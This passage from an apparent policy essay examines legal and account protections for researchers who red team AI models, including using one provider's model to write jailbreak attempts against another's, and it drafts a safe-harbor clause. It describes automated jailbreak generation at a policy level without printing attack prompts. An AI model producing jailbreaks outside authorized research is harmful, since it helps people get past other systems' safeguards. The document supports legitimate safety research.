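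Speed matters because models don't stay current for long. OpenAI reviews credit applications every three months and expects successful applicants to wait another four to six weeks, so a group that just misses a review could wait more than four months. The GPT-5.5 bio bounty ran for just over three months, from April 23 to July 27, so a group that needed the credits could have missed it entirely. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access suggests that quick decisions are possible when the provider checks identity first and leaves the harder questions for riskier work.

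Finally, students do much of the work in academic red teaming, and vetting through employers tends to leave them out. It seems reasonable to require that applicants be adults with verified identities, but not to require background checks and company-owned laptops for a study of a downloaded model. In one of its programs for scientists, Anthropic verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add other researchers. The same arrangement would let a professor vouch for a student who joins halfway through a project and end the student's access when they leave. The field also needs newcomers. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the number of people able and willing to red team frontier models has shrunk as the work has become more technical, though he thinks an undergraduate from outside the field could become competent without years of experience.

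## Whether safe harbors could protect this work

Unlike an access program, which protects only people a company has approved, a safe harbor protects anyone who follows published rules, so researchers can start work without waiting for approval. The idea comes from computer security, where many companies promise not to sue people who look for flaws in their systems, provided they avoid harm and report what they find. Whether a safe harbor would help a group that wants a closed model to write 4,000 jailbreak attempts depends on which company offers it and what that company promises.

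### What a company would promise

Longpre and colleagues argued that the current rules deter honest testers, and drafted two commitments for AI companies. Under one, a legal safe harbor, a company would not threaten or sue anyone whose good-faith research followed its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law. It would also give up claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and waive any of its own terms that conflicted with the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

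Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate any it had penalized wrongly. It would offer independent review of research proposals and a transparent appeals process. It could not limit research to keep the results from hurting its interests.

In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of the legal safe harbor was that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith.

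These promises would bind only the company. Prosecutors could still bring charges, although the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that they should not do so for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Some countries also ban generating certain content, whatever the purpose.

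A safe harbor would remove the contract restrictions and account penalties that hinder using a closed model to write jailbreaks, but it would not prevent refusals or blocks. So it would help most with closed models that already write jailbreaks when asked, such as the two that Hagendorff and colleagues used.

### Vouching beforehand or review afterward

A company that promises not to suspend researchers has to know who they are. Longpre and colleagues proposed two ways to find out.

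Trusted outside organizations, such as universities, could vouch for researchers in advance. Each organization would authorize its own people and answer for any misuse, and the AI company could trace their traffic to the organization's API keys. The University of Michigan played a similar role in social media research, acting as the intermediary for independent access to Meta's user data. Longpre and colleagues suggested starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that already shares AI companies' credits with researchers. They also acknowledged the main weakness of vouching, that a company could accept only a few partners or leave out its critics.

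The alternative is to review accounts after a system flags them. Researchers would first register their names, affiliations, API key, research focus, timeline and the sensitive topics they planned to test. If the company's systems flagged an unregistered account, the company could suspend it. For a registered account, the company would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, whether the violations matched the plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. If it still had concerns, it could suspend the account and contact the project's supervisor. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline such as 30 days.

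Registration suits automated red teaming well. When 3,800 of an account's 4,000 requests are flagged, the user is either abusing the model or running a benchmark, and a registered list of behaviors and dates would usually show which. But a 30-day appeal could still last longer than a student project, so the group would benefit much more if the company read the registration before suspending the account.

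One registration could also serve two companies. A university that vouched for a group wanting to use Claude to attack a GPT model could send the same form to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies would still have to accept the university's word.

### The open letter and the copyright petition

Longpre and colleagues published their proposal in March 2024 with an open letter asking companies to adopt it. The letter drew more than 350 signatories, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). Two companies had already taken steps toward such protections. According to Longpre and colleagues, Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if researchers disclosed the results, though it made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI had responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability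 research" and "academic model safety research", but did not make clear what those terms covered.

Supporters also tried to change the law. Section 1201 of the DMCA prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions, and the Librarian of Congress decides whether to grant them. Security researchers already had an exemption, and in 2023 a petitioner asked for another to cover research on bias in generative AI. The proposal, known as Class 4, grew to cover research into whether AI systems are trustworthy.

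The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection of good-faith hacking, wrote to the Copyright Office that August in support of the exemption. It cited the open letter's many signatories as evidence of a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The signatures are fair evidence that people in the field were worried, but they don't show how many had dropped or changed a project, because signing a letter takes very little effort.

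The NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported allowing the research, but the Office denied the request in October 2024. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was not a comment on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". In the same round, the Office renewed the existing security exemption, which nobody had opposed, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024).

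The refusal to grant a Section 1201 exemption matters less for attacker models than it may seem. A group that asks a closed model for a jailbreak and gets one hasn't bypassed that model's protections. Any Section 1201 claim would more likely come from the maker of the target model. Even then, an exemption would remove only one possible lawsuit. The company could still enforce its terms and close the account, and researchers have described those risks most often.

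In the current round, the U.S. Copyright Office set August 24, 2026, as the deadline for new petitions and issued its proposed rule on October 28. Any exemption it grants would run from October 2027 to October 2030, so a group planning a study now can't rely on one.

### Safe harbors since 2025

In February 2025, a year after the open letter, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer comprehensively protected outside evaluators. Safe harbors for conventional security research continued to spread. For example, the policy IBM (2025) issued that month protects people who test for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which would not obviously include a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice.

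The clearest advance is the AI Research Safe Harbor, which the bounty platform HackerOne launched on January 20, 2026, and which its customers can adopt alongside its older one for security (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it lifts conflicting terms, promises not to sue, and supports the researcher if a third party does. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* adds that the company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and cannot withdraw the protection retroactively. This meets the condition that Longpre and colleagues considered most important.

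HackerOne turns on its security safe harbor by default for new programs, but a company has to select its AI statement, and adopting that statement doesn't add any systems to the program's scope. HackerOne's announcement listed Anthropic among its customers but did not name any company that had adopted the AI statement. CyberScoop reported at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside research on their models. Neither company answered CyberScoop's request for comment.

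HackerOne's statement also contains no explicit promise about accounts. An exemption from the terms gives a suspended researcher strong grounds for appeal, but it doesn't stop an automated system from suspending the account.

Meanwhile, researchers and lawyers working on company audits took up the idea. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommended safe harbors that cover both lawsuits and account suspensions. To qualify, researchers would have to follow disclosed rules of engagement, practice responsible disclosure, not misuse sensitive information, and comply with the law. The paper rejected blanket immunity, and in a dispute researchers would have to show that they had met these conditions.

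Brundage and colleagues were more cautious than Longpre's group on one point, warning against a "liability gap" in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. That worry applies mainly to safe harbors that a legislature creates, because a company's promise not to sue a researcher doesn't affect other people's claims against either of them. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that companies could make such promises without waiting for legislation.

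### What the EU code gives evaluators

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the strongest protections so far, but they cover only evaluators whom a company has selected. Independent experts wrote the code, which came out on July 10, 2025, as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code binds only companies that sign it. The drafters discussed dropping the requirement for independent external evaluation but kept it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

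The relevant rules are in the code's chapter on safety and security, which the chairs expected to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers of the most advanced models. In the copy published as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories agree to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market, with regard to the risk under study
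- that version's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, if they are available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained only to be helpful

A signatory doesn't have to do this for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train on the evaluators' inputs or outputs without permission.

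Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" over evaluators' tests or publications. Evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. That is less than half the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues described as usual.

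The third kind of access should greatly reduce refusals, which an ordinary safe harbor does not address, because it provides a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. But this access is meant for monitoring risks from the signatory's own model, so a group that only wanted a model that would write jailbreaks would not qualify.

A group might qualify if it studied the attacking model. Hagendorff and colleagues, for example, measured how well reasoning models could jailbreak other models, which depends on the attacker's ability as much as the target's weakness. If the attacker's provider accepted that this ability contributes to a serious risk, the code could cover the attacker's side of such a study. The target's maker would have made no such promise unless it had also signed the code and selected the same group.

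### Why variant (b) needs two permissions

Variant (b) uses one company's model to attack another's, so it needs both companies' agreement. A safe harbor from the target model's maker doesn't change the group's contract with the attacking model's maker.

The problem would remain even if both companies adopted HackerOne's safe harbor as it is now worded. It covers good-faith research "conducted on an AI system owned or controlled by us". Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted it, and a group had Claude write jailbreaks for a GPT model. OpenAI's safe harbor would apply because the research would be on OpenAI's system. Anthropic's would not, because the group would be using Claude as a tool to investigate another company's model, so the group would still lack Anthropic's permission.

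The other texts have similar limits:

| Text | Who qualifies | Protection from account penalties | Use of the model to attack another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Good-faith researchers who follow the disclosure rules | Yes | Not covered; limited to research into the company's own systems |
| HackerOne's AI statement | Good-faith researchers on an adopter's system | Indirect, through the exemption from terms | Not covered |
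| EU code | Independent evaluators the company selects | Yes | Covered at most when the study assesses the attacker |
| Brundage and colleagues' recommendation | Researchers and auditors who follow best practices | Yes | Not addressed |

The other variants are simpler. In variant (a), where a model attacks another from the same maker, a single promise covers the target and could easily cover the attacker too. In variant (c), where the target is downloaded, the contract probably allows the work, and the group mainly needs protection for its account. The standard wording doesn't protect the account, again because the research isn't on the provider's system. Training an attacker on the outputs, as in variant (d), could fall outside HackerOne's definition of good faith if the trained attacker competes with the original model.

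Requiring two promises also slows the benefits of adoption. Consider the five providers whose terms appear earlier, and suppose that each forbids attacks on other companies' models, and attacks by them on its own, until it adopts a safe harbor covering both. There are 20 ways to pair an attacker from one company with a target from another. If *k* companies adopt, the number of permitted pairs is

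$$k(k-1)$$

Two adopters would open only 2 of the 20 pairs, and three would open 6. With downloaded targets, a single adopter would be enough to give researchers a protected closed attacker, so a provider that wanted to help could start there without a competitor's cooperation.

### A clause for attacker models

A safe harbor for this use would have to say that the provider's model may be the tool. In plain words, it could read:

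1. You may use our models to write jailbreak attempts for safety research. This overrides our rules against circumventing other services' guardrails and against unsolicited safety testing.
2. The target must be a model you run yourself, or one whose maker permits your test. A published safe harbor counts as permission if you meet its conditions.
3. Before you start, register the account, the target, the subjects you will test and the dates. You do not need to wait for our approval.
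4. We will not sue you over registered work. We will not suspend or slow your account because of it until a person has compared your traffic with the registration and heard from you.
5. You may not trick our model or evade our filters to get an attempt written. A refusal or block will not count against you.
6. Report working jailbreaks to the target's maker. We will not use them or pass them on without your agreement, unless the law requires it.
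7. This does not cover sexual material involving children. Training a model on the outputs needs separate permission.
8. If we disagree about whether you followed these rules, an independent reviewer will decide. If we withdraw this promise, work you have already done under it stays protected.

The first two points fill the gap in the existing texts. The attacker model's maker permits the use of its own model and relies on the target model's maker to permit testing of the target, so neither company has to authorize work on a system it doesn't control.

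The fifth point separates using the attacker model from jailbreaking it, a distinction that automated studies can easily blur. Registering the standard instructions in advance would give the reviewer a baseline for comparison.

The sixth addresses a conflict of interest, because the company that makes the attacker model learns of a competitor's weakness first. GitHub's bug bounty is a useful precedent. Before GitHub shares the substance of a researcher's report with an affected third party, it notifies the researcher and gets the third party to commit not to sue. An AI provider could adopt the same rule for jailbreaks that work on models beyond the registered target.

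A provider could adopt this clause without loosening its filters. That makes it easier to offer than the cybersecurity programs, but less useful to a group whose requests are refused.

### Whether malicious users would claim the protection

One objection to safe harbors is that criminals would claim to be researchers. A promise not to suspend accounts would take away the provider's quickest defense against them.

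Following an earlier proposal for research on social media, Longpre and colleagues answered that the protection depends on what a researcher does, which a company or court can check afterward. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to hurt people would have broken the conditions and would have no protection, so the company could still ban them.

The reply works well for lawsuits. A promise not to sue matters only once a dispute has begun, and by then there is evidence of what the person did. The company also gives up little by making the promise, because the threat of a lawsuit for breach of contract deters few criminals.

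It is weaker for account suspensions, which are meant to stop harm before it happens. If someone posing as a researcher already has 100 working jailbreaks, a ban a month later won't remove them. Even so, the extra risk depends on how fast the provider would otherwise have acted. A safe harbor would add little risk for a single run of 4,000 requests, which can finish before anyone reads a warning. It would add more if an abuser used the account for weeks.

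If a safe harbor leaves the filters unchanged, someone posing as a researcher gets the same model as every other customer and gains only more time before a suspension. Some open-weight models will also write jailbreaks, with no account needed. The risk would be larger if closed models turned out to be much better attackers than open-weight ones, or if the provider also reduced safeguards. With reduced safeguards, checking afterward isn't enough, and there is a strong case for vetting people first.

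Registration would keep out many impostors before review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 genuine groups and 3,000 impostors claim protection, and that reviewers judge 95% of each correctly. They would accept 285 genuine groups and 150 impostors, so about a third of the protected accounts would belong to impostors. If registration through a recognized institution cut the number of impostors to 100, reviewers would accept only 5, or about 2% of protected accounts.

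But if 60 of the genuine groups had no institution behind them, the provider would turn them away, even though a safe harbor was supposed to protect anyone who followed the rules. Longpre and colleagues' sketch makes affiliation with a recognized institution one of the tests, so it would have excluded some independent researchers too. A provider could let independent researchers register with a verified identity and a lower limit on requests, which would give them access while limiting what an impostor could collect.

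Later checks also require a standard. HackerOne tells companies and researchers who disagree about good faith to look to best practices. Computer security has had decades to develop them, but Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers disagreed even about whether to notify a company before publishing. Brundage and colleagues suggested that a future oversight body for AI auditors could supply such practices. Until that body exists, the safe harbor's own rules would have to be specific enough for an outsider to apply.

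Longpre and colleagues conceded that the counterarguments needed more study. A provider could test them at modest risk by offering the clause for six months, only for downloaded targets and with its normal filters on. It could then report how many people registered, how many broke the rules, and how many jailbreaks turned up in real abuse.
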